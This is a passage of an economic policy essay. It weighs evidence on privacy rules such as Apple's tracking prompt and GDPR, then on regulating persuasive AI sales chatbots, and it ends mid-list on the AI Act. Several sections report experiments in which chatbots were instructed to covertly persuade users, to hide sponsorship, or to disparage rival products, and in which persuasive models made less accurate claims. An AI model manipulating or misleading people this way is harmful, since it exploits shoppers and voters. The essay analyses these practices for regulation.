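The shoe shop's accounts record the loss when it loses a sale, but nobody records the fraud a runner escapes because a criminal never obtained her data, and even she doesn't know she escaped it. This is a large part of why more studies examine the costs of privacy rules than their benefits, an imbalance that France's CNIL also criticised. Researchers can see avoided harm only as a fall in recorded harm, and most harm goes unrecorded. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) puts consumers' fraud losses in 2024 at $12.8 billion, but *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud* (Başaran Şahin, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates as high as $196 billion, about 15 times as much.

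### Fraud complaints after ATT

Fraudsters want much the same data as advertisers. Recent data lets them use a stolen card before the bank cancels it, and linked data lets them impersonate someone. The data broker Epsilon, for example, sold lists of financially vulnerable people to fraud rings that promoted sweepstakes and psychic services. Companies that share data rarely pay for the resulting fraud, so they have little reason to prevent it.

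Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, tested whether ATT reduced such fraud. The August 2025 revision uses complaints made from January 2019 to June 2022 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that handles disputes with banks, lenders and credit bureaus. The team measured each zip code's (US postal area's) exposure to ATT by the share of its smartphone users who had an iPhone before ATT. They estimated this share, which averaged 46 per cent, from phone location records of visits to shops and banks.

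The team then compared zip codes in the same county and month. After ATT, zip codes where the iPhone share was 10 percentage points higher had 6.1 per cent fewer complaints. If two neighbourhoods with that gap each filed 100 complaints a year before ATT, and the one with fewer iPhones now files 130, the estimate implies about 122 in the other (130 × 0.939). Complaints were rising everywhere, so ATT slowed the increase rather than reversing it.

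| Type of complaint | Change for a 10-point higher iPhone share |
|---|---|
| All complaints to the Bureau | −6.1% |
| Credit reporting | −5.5% |
| Debt collection | −5.7% |
| Student loans and mortgages | No clear effect |
| Identity theft reports to the FTC | −2.5% |
| All complaints in the FTC's wider network | −1.1% |

The pattern across complaint types supports the team's explanation. Misused personal data often leads to false entries on a credit report or demands for debts the person doesn't owe, but it rarely leads to a mortgage dispute. If people in iPhone-heavy areas had simply become less inclined to complain, mortgage complaints should have fallen too.

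The size of the effect is less certain. iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and the pandemic may have affected them differently. Adjusting for differences in age, education, income and unemployment reduced the estimate by up to half. The estimate also changed between versions of the study, from 2.6 per cent in Bian, Pagel and Tang (2023) to 13.3 per cent in Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2024) and then 6.1 per cent in 2025. Changes in the statistical model may explain some of this variation. A cautious regulator could use a range of 3 to 6 per cent.

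Fraudsters might also have turned from iPhone users to Android users, which would make the estimated benefit too large. The effect was strongest in areas with the most iPhones, where fraudsters had the fewest Android users to turn to, so a large shift within neighbourhoods seems unlikely. A shift between neighbourhoods is harder to rule out.

Bian and colleagues looked for the opposite effect after Congress repealed privacy rules for internet providers in 2017. Complaints rose by about 4 to 6 per cent in areas where providers' data collection was one standard deviation higher. This test is weaker than it looks because the rules had never taken full effect, and the team measured data collection using privacy labels that Apple introduced only in December 2020.

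The team also found that posts about Apple devices on dark-web forums fell by over 30 per cent after ATT, relative to posts about trades such as drugs and weapons. They describe this evidence as indicative because the most sophisticated criminals use closed markets.

### The value of the avoided fraud, and who received it

To put a value on the benefit, Bian and colleagues started from the $6 billion in fraud losses that consumers reported in 2021. Complaints involving a loss of money fell by 1.1 per cent for each 10 points of iPhone share, and iPhones make up about half of American smartphones. The team also multiplied by the 83 per cent of users who refused tracking:

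0.011 × 5 × 0.83 × $6 billion = $274 million a year.

The saving should not be multiplied by 0.83. The 1.1 per cent figure comes from comparing areas by how many people had iPhones, including those who allowed tracking, so it already accounts for the fact that not everyone refused. Without the 0.83, the saving is $330 million a year, or about a dollar for each US resident.

Both figures are rough. The standard error of the 1.1 per cent estimate implies a 95 per cent range from a saving of about $700 million to an extra loss of about $50 million. The calculation also leaves out unreported fraud. If total losses were also 15 times reported losses in 2021, and ATT prevented the same share of unreported losses as of reported ones, the saving would be about $5 billion, so the assumption about unreported fraud matters more than the statistical uncertainty.

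The direct protection went to iPhone owners, who are richer than average. Bian and colleagues found in 2023 that complaints fell more in zip codes with larger shares of Black, Asian, teenage or female residents. These results compare zip codes, so they don't prove that the people in those groups were the ones who benefited. The results are no longer in the main text of the paper's 2025 version.

Complaint data also give some victims too little weight. In earlier fraud cases, victims in heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as those in heavily white areas, according to research that Bian and colleagues cite. Adjusting for this difference raised the 2025 estimate from 6.1 to 6.9 per cent.

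### Whether targeted advertisements offer good deals

A targeted advertisement can leave a buyer worse off without fraud if it leads her to a worse deal than she would have found herself. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) asked 487 people to browse websites on their own computers and copy the links from advertisements they saw. The researchers then used ordinary search results to find a competitor for each advertised product. Participants later assessed the advertised products, the competing products and some random ones.

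Identical products tended to cost more in the advertisements than in the search results, and the advertisements more often came from low-quality sellers. The team repeated the experiment about a year later with 490 people and got similar results, according to Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024). Jiang reports in *Discussion “Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare”* that prices in advertisements were on average 25 per cent higher in the second experiment.

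Participants found the advertised products more relevant than random ones, but in the second experiment this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for products that people had already searched for. Showing a runner a shoe she looked at yesterday saves her little effort.

These results don't measure the effect of a privacy rule, which replaces a well-targeted advertisement with a poorly targeted one or none, rather than with search results. If the runner would have paid €100 for a pair of shoes in an advertisement but could find it for €80 by searching, she saves €20 when the advertisement disappears and she searches. If she sees an advertisement for garden furniture instead and never thinks of shoes, she gains nothing and may miss a pair she would have liked. The second experiment produced the same ranking, with search results benefiting participants the most, targeted advertisements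 less and random products the least.

A few large sellers dominated the search results, while the advertisements more often featured small and unfamiliar ones. A rule that sends shoppers back to search may therefore save them money but leave small shops with fewer customers. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues caution that their findings cover display advertisements on websites and may not extend to social media or mobile apps, where ATT changed advertising most.

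*Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer purchases, while people who removed one became less satisfied with what they had bought. Ad blockers remove every kind of advertisement, so this is evidence about advertising in general. Blockers may also hide useful offers. In another study, cited by Schnadower Mustri and colleagues, people spent less after installing a blocker, and the drop was largest for brands that were new to them.

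### What people give up for privacy

People may also value not being tracked even if tracking never leads to fraud or a bad purchase. Most iPhone users refused tracking, but refusing took one tap and they gave up nothing, so it is weak evidence of how much they care.

A choice is more informative when people have to give something up. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) examines the labels that Apple has required since December 2020, which tell users what data an app collects. The labels reduced weekly downloads by 14 per cent relative to Android, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases by 15 per cent, according to the 2023 fraud study by Bian and colleagues. So some people gave up apps they would otherwise have used. They may have lost little if they found a similar app with a better label, and the figures can't be converted into a price.

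A regulator can put a price on privacy by asking what people would pay to stop tracking, or what payment they would accept to allow it. The two answers can differ widely. Someone with €10 left at the end of the month can't pay €20 for privacy, but she might refuse €20 to give it up. Asking what people would pay therefore gives richer people more influence over the result.

Evidence on differences between groups is limited. Richer and older Facebook users valued privacy more, but worry about the consequences of losing it varies less. In an American survey that Bian and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of people in every demographic group called identity theft an important concern.

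Dubé and colleagues see privacy rules as paternalistic, because the rules rest on the assumption that people should care more about privacy than they do. Moradi and colleagues reply that people do care but face obstacles, such as manipulative consent screens. ATT gives this reply some support, since most people refused tracking when Apple asked them one short question. But Apple chose the word "track", which may have encouraged refusal. If many more people agree to "linking" under the redesigned European prompt than agreed to tracking, their earlier refusals were a poor guide to how much they value privacy.

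### Whether free services survived

Moradi and colleagues reviewed the economic research and concluded that recent privacy rules have not meaningfully reduced free products and services. They cite the finding by Cheyre and colleagues that app developers adapted to ATT, and a long-term study of news websites that found no significant effect of GDPR on how much new content EU sites produced or how much people engaged with it on social media. They also concluded from research on fraud, advertised products and ad blockers that limits on targeting can benefit consumers.

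The most serious evidence against the first conclusion concerns children's content. After Google restricted tracking in children's games, those games were less likely to receive new features and more likely to leave the store. After the FTC made YouTube stop behavioural tracking on children's videos, channels posted fewer of them, and 42 per cent of the channels that had made both children's and other videos stopped making children's videos.

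Moradi and colleagues answer that advertising to children is harmful and that many of these products were poor. They may be right, but both points could be true even if free services shrank. Their argument also needs evidence about the quality of the games and videos that disappeared.

They make a similar point about the apps that left Google's store around the time of GDPR, many of which had few users and no recent updates. But this doesn't account for the apps that never entered the store. Janßen and colleagues found that the entry of apps that went on to succeed fell at about the same rate as entry overall, so consumers would have wanted some of the missing apps, though GDPR may not have caused the decline.

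The results may differ because some rules were stricter than others. ATT and GDPR let users agree to tracking, whereas the restrictions on children's content ruled out behavioural targeting for an entire product. The first conclusion therefore fits mild rules better than outright bans. The second conclusion is only that limits *can* help consumers, and the fraud evidence is enough to support it.

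Acquisti co-wrote the review, the advertising experiments, the ad-blocker study and the ATT study by Cheyre and colleagues. The case for benefits therefore relies heavily on one group of researchers, much as the evidence on higher prices relies on people who worked at Meta.

### Where the two sides disagree

| Question | Those who stress harm | Those who stress benefits | Source of disagreement |
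|---|---|---|---|
| Did ATT reduce the supply of apps? | Fewer new apps appeared at first | The number of apps later recovered | Time horizon |
| Was the loss of children's content harmful? | Children have fewer games and videos | Much of it was poor and carried harmful advertising | What counts as a benefit |
| Do targeted advertisements help shoppers? | People click on them and buy more | The products cost more and the sellers are worse | What counts as a benefit |
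| Did ATT raise prices? | Prices rose more in exposed industries | The pandemic may explain the difference | Facts |

Measuring over a longer period can strengthen the case for or against the rules. The supply of apps recovered, and the estimated effect on fraud complaints grew when Bian and colleagues extended their data to the end of 2024. Both results favour the rules. But if a rule discourages investors from funding new companies, consumers might not notice the missing products for years.

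Both sides could be right about prices. Targeted advertisements may lead individual shoppers to expensive offers while also keeping prices down generally by helping small sellers compete. An experiment that compares offers on a single day can't detect the second effect.

### A procedure for recording gains and losses

A regulator can reduce the bias towards recorded losses by drawing up the list of effects before looking for data:

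1. Name every group that the rule might affect, and give each one an entry for gains and an entry for losses. Separate poorer from richer people wherever the effect might differ.
2. Mark each entry as measured, disputed or unknown. Write "unknown" where there is no evidence, because readers will take a blank or a zero to mean no effect.
3. For each measured entry, give the range, the period and the population it covers.
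4. Mark transfers, so that nobody counts them as losses to society.
5. Check for double counting. If people value privacy because they fear fraud, adding that value to the avoided fraud counts part of the benefit twice.

For ATT, the result might look like this:

| Group | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Small shops that relied on Meta | Fewer new customers (measured, size disputed) | Unknown |
| Their competitors | Unknown | Customers who switched to them, a transfer (unknown) |
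| iPhone users at risk of fraud | None expected | Fewer complaints (measured), money saved (very uncertain) |
| Shoppers | Higher prices (disputed) | Fewer overpriced purchases (unknown) |
| Users of free apps | Fewer new apps at first (measured) | Less tracking (measured), its value to them (unknown) |
| Poorer people | Fewer suitable offers (unknown) | Less fraud (unknown by income) |

A regulator can still make a decision when some entries are unknown by working out how large they would need to be to change the answer. Suppose a rule covers 10 million people, costs €50 million a year excluding transfers, and prevents €20 million of fraud a year. The unmeasured gains then have to be worth at least €30 million a year, or €3 per person, for the rule to be worthwhile. The regulator can survey people about whether less tracking is worth that much to them, and report the answers by income and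 age.

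## How to judge whether the evidence applies to persuasive AI

A regulator can test whether a finding about GDPR or ATT applies to a rule on persuasive AI by asking four questions. What does the rule take away from sellers? How much did that add to their sales? Which sellers depended on it? Would buyers, on reflection, have wanted to make the purchases that the rule prevents?

### What the rule takes away

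ATT made it harder for the shoe shop to find runners, but it didn't change what the shop could say to them. A sales chatbot talks to customers who have already arrived, and its effect comes mainly from what it writes. Losing personal data would make it less persuasive only if its messages depended on that data.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much such data helps. They instructed 19 AI models to persuade British adults on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. Some changes to the models or their instructions added much more than others:

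| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| New training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |

No method of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one point. The simplest gave the model the person's opinion and their reasons for it, and the most elaborate also used data such as age, gender and party. Post-training, which adjusts a model after it has learned from general text, increased persuasion by up to 51 per cent. In the most successful method aimed at persuasion, the model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose among them. Telling the model to use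 facts increased persuasion by 27 per cent, while telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to persuade.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to invent facts persuaded no better. A ban on false claims may therefore cost honest sellers little, as long as their chatbots have enough true things to say.

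Personalisation may matter more in shops than in politics. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) cites an experiment in which personalised marketing messages influenced people significantly more than general ones. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), customers were more likely to choose a book when the chatbot tailored its praise of the book to them. The experiment didn't vary the tailoring independently, so this is only an association. The chatbots could also learn what they needed from the conversation, without outside data.

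Field evidence points to a small effect. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an online retailer replaced some of its roughly 2,000 staff-written phone notifications with 2.7 million AI-written variants. Clicks rose by 3.1 per cent and orders by 2.8 per cent. The retailer sent AI messages to only about 40 per cent of the treated group, so the effect on people who received them was probably larger. The test also changed who wrote the messages, so personalisation may not explain the whole gain.

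A rule that removes personal data would thus leave most of a chatbot's persuasive effect in place, and the losses that followed ATT don't measure what a rule on persuasion would cost. But a loss would spread through a shop's accounts in the same way under either kind of rule. Suppose the shoe shop pays €150 to bring 100 visitors to its app and ten of them buy, so each customer costs €15. If a rule on persuasion reduces the buyers to nine, each customer costs €16.67, and the shop's profit on a pair falls from €5 to €3.33. Worse targeting can produce the same result by bringing in visitors less likely to buy.

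### How strongly AI persuades

AI can now persuade better than skilled people in written conversation. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

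Another experiment used real money, which makes it closer to a purchase. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised funds for over many years. Canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

AI's advantage came from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

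Among people whom the team contacted again after five to ten months, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Fading protects shoppers less than it protects voters who have time to reconsider, because a shopper can buy shoes while the effect is strongest and no longer want them once it fades.

These experiments put people into a persuasive conversation, which may rarely happen in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For some voters, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, support for the policy had moved an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction,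 which could be chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

The covert chatbot changed people's views less than the open one, partly because 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw the argument. But even those who did see it changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation. When the covert chatbot raised the policy, it typically used 54 words to discuss it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users of the covert chatbot also became slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company can lose customers through covert persuasion.

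A shoe shop's sales chatbot is more like the open conversation than the covert one, because the customer raises the subject. A general assistant that slips a sponsored brand into unrelated conversations is closer to the covert case. Restricting persuasion is therefore likely to cost more for the shop's chatbot than for the general assistant, although neither political experiment measured sales.

### What AI does to sales

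Fang and colleagues provide the largest field evidence on purchases. A retail platform that sells across more than 100 countries and regions tested AI on randomly chosen customers or products between September 2023 and June 2024:

| Use of AI | What it replaced | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
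| Writing product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | +2.1% |
| Writing phone notifications | Mostly standard messages by staff | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| Writing titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (could be chance) |

The 16.3 per cent gain applies to customers who had asked a question, not to all of the platform's sales. It is also the gain from having a chatbot rather than no service at all. A rule against manipulation would still let the shop answer questions, so the rule's cost is the difference in sales between a manipulative chatbot and an honest one. That difference could be much smaller, and this experiment can't measure it.

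Some of the gains clearly came from giving customers more information. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5 per cent for products whose previous descriptions had fewer than 50 words, and had no significant effect on products with longer descriptions. Return rates did not rise in any of the tests with data on returns, and customers who had used the chatbot gave slightly better ratings. This is some evidence against widespread deception, but people who feel misled may not bother to send goods back to another country.

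Inexperienced customers responded most to AI. They may have had the most to learn or been the easiest to sway, and the sales figures fit both explanations. Two of the study's authors consulted for the platform and a third worked there.

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of persuasion, because it compares chatbots with and without an instruction to persuade. About 2,000 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles, picked at random, were "sponsored". Afterwards they could keep the book or exchange it for $1.

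| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share choosing one |
|---|---|
| Search results that listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Fewer than a quarter of people noticed any bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, and the small reduction from labels could be due to chance. The most effective techniques made the other books less appealing. Chatbots warned about those books or described them flatly, and both techniques predicted success better than praise for the sponsored book did.

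Persuasion changed which book people chose, but it did not measurably change the share who preferred their book to a dollar, which stayed between 30 and 39 per cent. The chatbot seems to have moved customers between books without making more people want one. If the same happens in real shops, most sales that one seller loses because of a rule will go to another. The experiment doesn't settle this, because participants weren't spending their own money and the books were cheap.

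The results of a trial of a specialised AI sales agent on live websites need independent confirmation. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that the agent, which had filters against false scarcity and invented discounts, raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent on shopping and travel sites without increasing returns. If correct, these results would suggest that a seller can gain from AI without manipulation. But Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent, and the results had no independent statistical review. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The agent reportedly earned 16.9 per cent more per visitor than a leading general-purpose model in the same chat window, which implies that the general-purpose model earned about 6 per cent less than having no chatbot (1.10 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94).

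### Which sellers depend on persuasive AI

Small shops lost more under ATT because they needed help to find new customers. They may also depend more than large shops on AI to serve customers. Many small sellers on the platform that Fang and colleagues studied cannot afford staff to answer questions in several languages. In a further test, the chatbot performed about as well as the platform's own staff. If a rule made chatbots unusable, a large shop could return to human staff at a higher cost, but a small one might have to leave questions unanswered.

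Direct evidence that small sellers gain more is weak. In the tests that included independent sellers, the estimated gains were often larger for small and new ones, but the differences could be due to chance. The chatbot test covered only goods that the platform itself sold, so its results can't be used to compare sellers by size.

Large firms may have an advantage in making AI persuasive because they can afford the best models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models differed in how well they changed political views, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. However, 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that expensive models aren't essential. Software that selected the most persuasive replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from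 about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from 2024.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than the model. That software learned from 56,283 conversations with a known result, and a shop with 50 chats a day would need three years to collect that many. Small shops also can't easily test which techniques work. The retail platform detected its 2.1 per cent gain from product descriptions in a test on 4.8 million customers, more than any small shop has.

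A small shop can avoid both problems by buying a ready-made sales agent from a company that learns from thousands of shops. The shop then depends on that company, much as it depended on Meta to find customers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that cheap AI could help small organisations compete with richer ones, but that suppliers could gain power by deciding what their models will argue for.

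Small sellers probably gain most from basic service, such as prompt answers in the customer's language, while large firms probably gain most from persuasion refined on large amounts of data. If so, a rule that makes all chatbots expensive would mainly hurt small sellers, and a rule against refined pressure techniques would mainly hurt large firms and AI suppliers. A regulator can check this by asking firms of each size what share of their sales follows a conversation with AI, and what they would use instead of the AI.

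### How manipulation affects prices

A seller that manipulates people into wanting its product may also be able to raise its price, so the harm can go beyond the purchases that buyers regret.

Dai and Koh model a single seller that can increase how much people are willing to pay. They count influence through AI chatbots as a form of advertising. Suppose a shop sells a running plan that costs nothing to copy, and 100 runners value it at amounts spread evenly between €0 and €100. The shop must charge everyone the same price. Without persuasion, its best price is €50. Half the runners buy at that price, and a higher one would lose too many buyers.

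Now suppose that raising a runner's valuation by *d* euros costs the shop 0.02*d*² euros, so an extra €10 costs €2 and an extra €20 costs €8. Traditional advertising raises everyone's valuation by the same amount, and the shop's best price becomes €57. A chatbot that can treat each runner differently lets the shop do much better. At any price *p*, the shop

- leaves alone the runners who would pay *p* anyway
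- raises other runners' valuations to exactly *p*, because going further would be a waste
- ignores runners whom it would cost more than *p* to persuade.

The lowest valuation worth raising, *x*, is where the cost of persuasion equals the price: 0.02(*p* − *x*)² = *p*, or *x* = *p* − √(50*p*). The shop's profit is its revenue minus the total cost of persuasion:

*p*(100 − *x*) − (0.02 ÷ 3)(*p* − *x*)³.

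Profit is highest when *p* is about €82 and *x* about €18. The prices in this table are Dai and Koh's, converted to euros, and the other figures follow from their assumptions:

| | No advertising | Same advertising for all | Individual persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €50 | €57 | €82 |
| Runners who buy | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Shop's profit after advertising | €2,500 | €2,857 | €4,976 |
| Buyers' benefit, by original valuations | €1,250 | €816 | −€1,889 |
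| Total, by original valuations | €3,750 | €3,673 | €3,087 |
| Buyers' benefit, by new valuations | €1,250 | €1,633 | €162 |
| Total, by new valuations | €3,750 | €4,490 | €5,138 |

A seller that raises its price normally loses customers, which keeps prices down. Persuading customers individually removes this restraint because the seller can win them back. A runner who values the plan at €60 used to pay €50 and gain €10, but now pays €82 and loses €22. A runner who values it at €90 also pays €32 more, although the chatbot never tried to change her mind. Manipulation can harm even customers who resist it or never encounter it.

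If advertising makes people enjoy the plan more, their new valuations are the right measure, and society gains. If it misleads them, their original valuations are the right measure, and society loses even though the shop's profit nearly doubles. A regulator judging manipulation should therefore use the original valuations. Buyers as a group lose from individual persuasion in both cases.

The model is more useful for predicting the direction of these effects than their size. It has only one seller, and rivals would make it harder to charge €82. It also assumes that the advertiser knows what each person would pay and can change that amount precisely, which is far beyond what the experiments show. Fang and colleagues found that AI led more people to buy but did not increase what each buyer spent. But they held prices fixed, so their results can't show whether sellers would eventually charge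 more.

Dai and Koh also consider a seller that controls what customers learn about its product. The seller profits most by hiding how well the product suits each person and using persuasion to make everyone want it more. But AI can also increase sales by informing people, as the gains from fuller product descriptions show. A regulator needs to separate these two kinds of extra sales, because only the sales that come from information are clearly a loss if they disappear.

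### Which lost sales count as a social cost

Return to the shoes that cost the shop €60 to buy and deliver and sell for €80. When a rule stops a sale and the buyer gets nothing instead, society loses if the shoes were worth €90 to her and gains if they were worth only €50. A buyer who would value them at €70 if nobody misled her falls in between:

| Worth to the buyer | Effect on her | Effect on the shop | Combined effect |
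|---|---|---|---|
| €90 | −€10 | −€20 | −€30 |
| €70 | +€10 | −€20 | −€10 |
| €50 | +€30 | −€20 | +€10 |

The €70 case is harder. She would reject the sale on reflection, yet the combined effect of losing it is negative because she values the shoes at €10 more than they cost to supply. The shop could still sell them to her honestly for €70 or less. Since the rule stops the shop from overcharging her, a regulator has good reason not to count the lost sale as a social cost. A regulator who counts it anyway should enter €10, not the shop's €20 of lost profit or €80 of lost revenue.

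Researchers can estimate how many purchases people would reject by telling them how the seller influenced them and letting them choose again. Salvi and colleagues did this by revealing which books were sponsored. The share of people who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 35 per cent, in each of the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. About one in seven of those who had first kept their book therefore changed their mind. Among people who had used an ordinary search, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

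One in seven is a rough estimate of the share of sales that fail this test. It may be too high if some people gave up a book they liked because they resented the manipulation, or too low for sponsored books because the group also includes people who had chosen other titles. People may also defend a choice they have just made, so a second test a few weeks later would be useful. The share could be quite different for expensive products or for techniques that exploit fear or loneliness.

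### How this changes the reading of small sellers' losses

Suppose a small shop loses 100 shoe sales after a new rule. It loses €8,000 in revenue and €2,000 in profit, whatever the reason. The cost to society depends on what the buyers do and what the shoes were worth to them. In this invented example, one rule makes honest advertising less precise and the other bans manipulation:

| What happens to the 100 sales | Less precise advertising | Ban on manipulation |
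|---|---|---|
| Buyer gets an equally good pair elsewhere at the same price (no change in total) | 40 | 40 |
| Buyer goes without shoes worth €90 to her (−€30 each) | 60 | 35 |
| Buyer avoids shoes worth €50 to her (+€10 each) | 0 | 25 |
| Combined effect | −€1,800 | −€800 |

The shop's accounts look the same under both rules, but the ban costs society less than half as much. Adding up lost revenue, as studies of ATT do, would give a cost of €8,000 in both cases.

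The loss still hurts the small shop's owner, and a regulator may want to give small firms time to adapt. But the size of the loss is a poor argument for letting a shop keep a technique if many of its customers would reject the sales on reflection. A large loss could mean that the shop relied heavily on manipulation. Some of its lost customers would go to other small shops that had sold honestly. This matters more if AI persuades mainly by disparaging the alternatives, as it did in the book experiment, because the sellers of those alternatives would get their customers back.

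### Which findings carry over

The estimates from GDPR and ATT are more useful for showing where to look for an AI rule's effects and how to measure them than for predicting how large those effects will be.

| Finding from the privacy rules | Does it apply to AI persuasion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed shops lost 8 to 40 per cent of revenue relative to others | No | ATT removed data for finding customers, while AI persuades mainly through its message |
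| Small sellers lose more | In part | They may depend on AI for basic service, but large firms may gain more from refined persuasion |
| Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms | Yes | Legal advice and record-keeping cost a small firm more in proportion to its sales under any rule |
| Large platforms can gain market share | In part | AI suppliers could gain if a rule leaves out their own assistants, but lose if it covers them |
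| A rule-maker that competes with the firms it binds may favour itself | Yes | AI companies both write terms of use and can sell recommendations |
| Less effective advertising may raise prices | No, for manipulation | Manipulation can itself raise prices, so curbing it may lower them |
| Free services may get worse for poorer users | In part | It depends on how much a free chatbot earns from persuasive advertising |
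| Less tracking reduced fraud complaints | No | That gain came from limits on personal data, so a rule on persuasion needs its own evidence of avoided harm |
| A seller's lost revenue overstates the cost to society | Yes, more strongly | Some lost sales are ones that buyers would have rejected |
| Comparing more and less exposed firms can reveal a rule's effect | Yes | The method works if someone measures firms' use of AI before the rule begins |

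## How to choose what a rule forbids and whom it binds

Anyone drafting a rule on persuasive AI has to decide what to restrict, who must comply, how to treat small firms, and whether to ban a practice or let users decide whether to allow it. Each decision shifts costs among shops, AI companies and consumers.

Two EU texts illustrate these choices. The AI Act, a 2024 law, has prohibited some forms of AI manipulation since February 2025. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it. The proposal would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add new rules for digital markets.

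| What the rule restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| The data a seller uses (input rule) | Digital Fairness Act, Article 12, on advertising based on profiles |
| What a model is able to do (capability rule) | The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI |
| How a business treats people (conduct rule) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a); Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 |
| How a business treats certain groups | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b); Digital Fairness Act, Article 13 |
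| What a seller may keep secret (disclosure rule) | New York's law on prices set with personal data |

### Limits on data

Profiling means using software to evaluate people from their personal data. Article 12 would forbid traders from using profiling to target advertisements if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this mostly extends existing platform rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, to other traders. The Digital Markets Act, which covers only the largest platforms, limits their use of personal data for targeted advertising without consent, as Inside Privacy notes.

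An input rule mainly costs sellers who need data to find customers, as ATT did. Article 12 should cost them much less, because a shoe shop could still target adults who run.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI needs little personal data to persuade, which weakens input rules. Customers also volunteer information. If a woman tells a shop's chatbot that she has depression, that is health data, and Article 12 would stop the shop from using it to target advertisements at her. If she says that she is lonely or has just lost her job, the shop could exploit that weakness, but neither fact belongs to the law's sensitive categories.

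Input rules, which restrict the data a system may use, are easier to enforce than the alternatives. An inspector can check which data enter a system without judging its messages, and Apple could enforce much of ATT by making the phone return zeros in place of its advertising identifier. A drafter might therefore keep a narrow input rule for the most sensitive data and use other rules for the conversation.

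### Limits on what a model can do

A capability rule applies before anyone uses the model to sell anything. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes close to one. Signatories that develop the most powerful models agree to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, among other risks. A stricter rule might cap a model's score on a test of persuasion.

Such a cap would affect every shop that uses the model, including honest ones. AI's advantage over skilled debaters came from supplying a lot of information quickly, so a less persuasive model would probably also be worse at explaining why a wider sole is comfortable. Large firms would also find the cap easier to escape, because they are more likely to have the engineers and past conversations needed to make a weaker model more persuasive.

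A narrower rule would restrict how developers train sales models. For example, it could forbid rewarding a model for completed sales unless the developer also penalises it for false claims and for purchases that customers later regret. Developers would pay for compliance first and pass some of the cost on in their fees. An inspector could check training records, though regret takes time to appear, and a return doesn't always indicate regret because the customer may have ordered the wrong size.

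### Limits on how businesses treat people

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is a conduct rule with a high threshold. An authority has to prove that:

1. someone supplied or used an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
2. the aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
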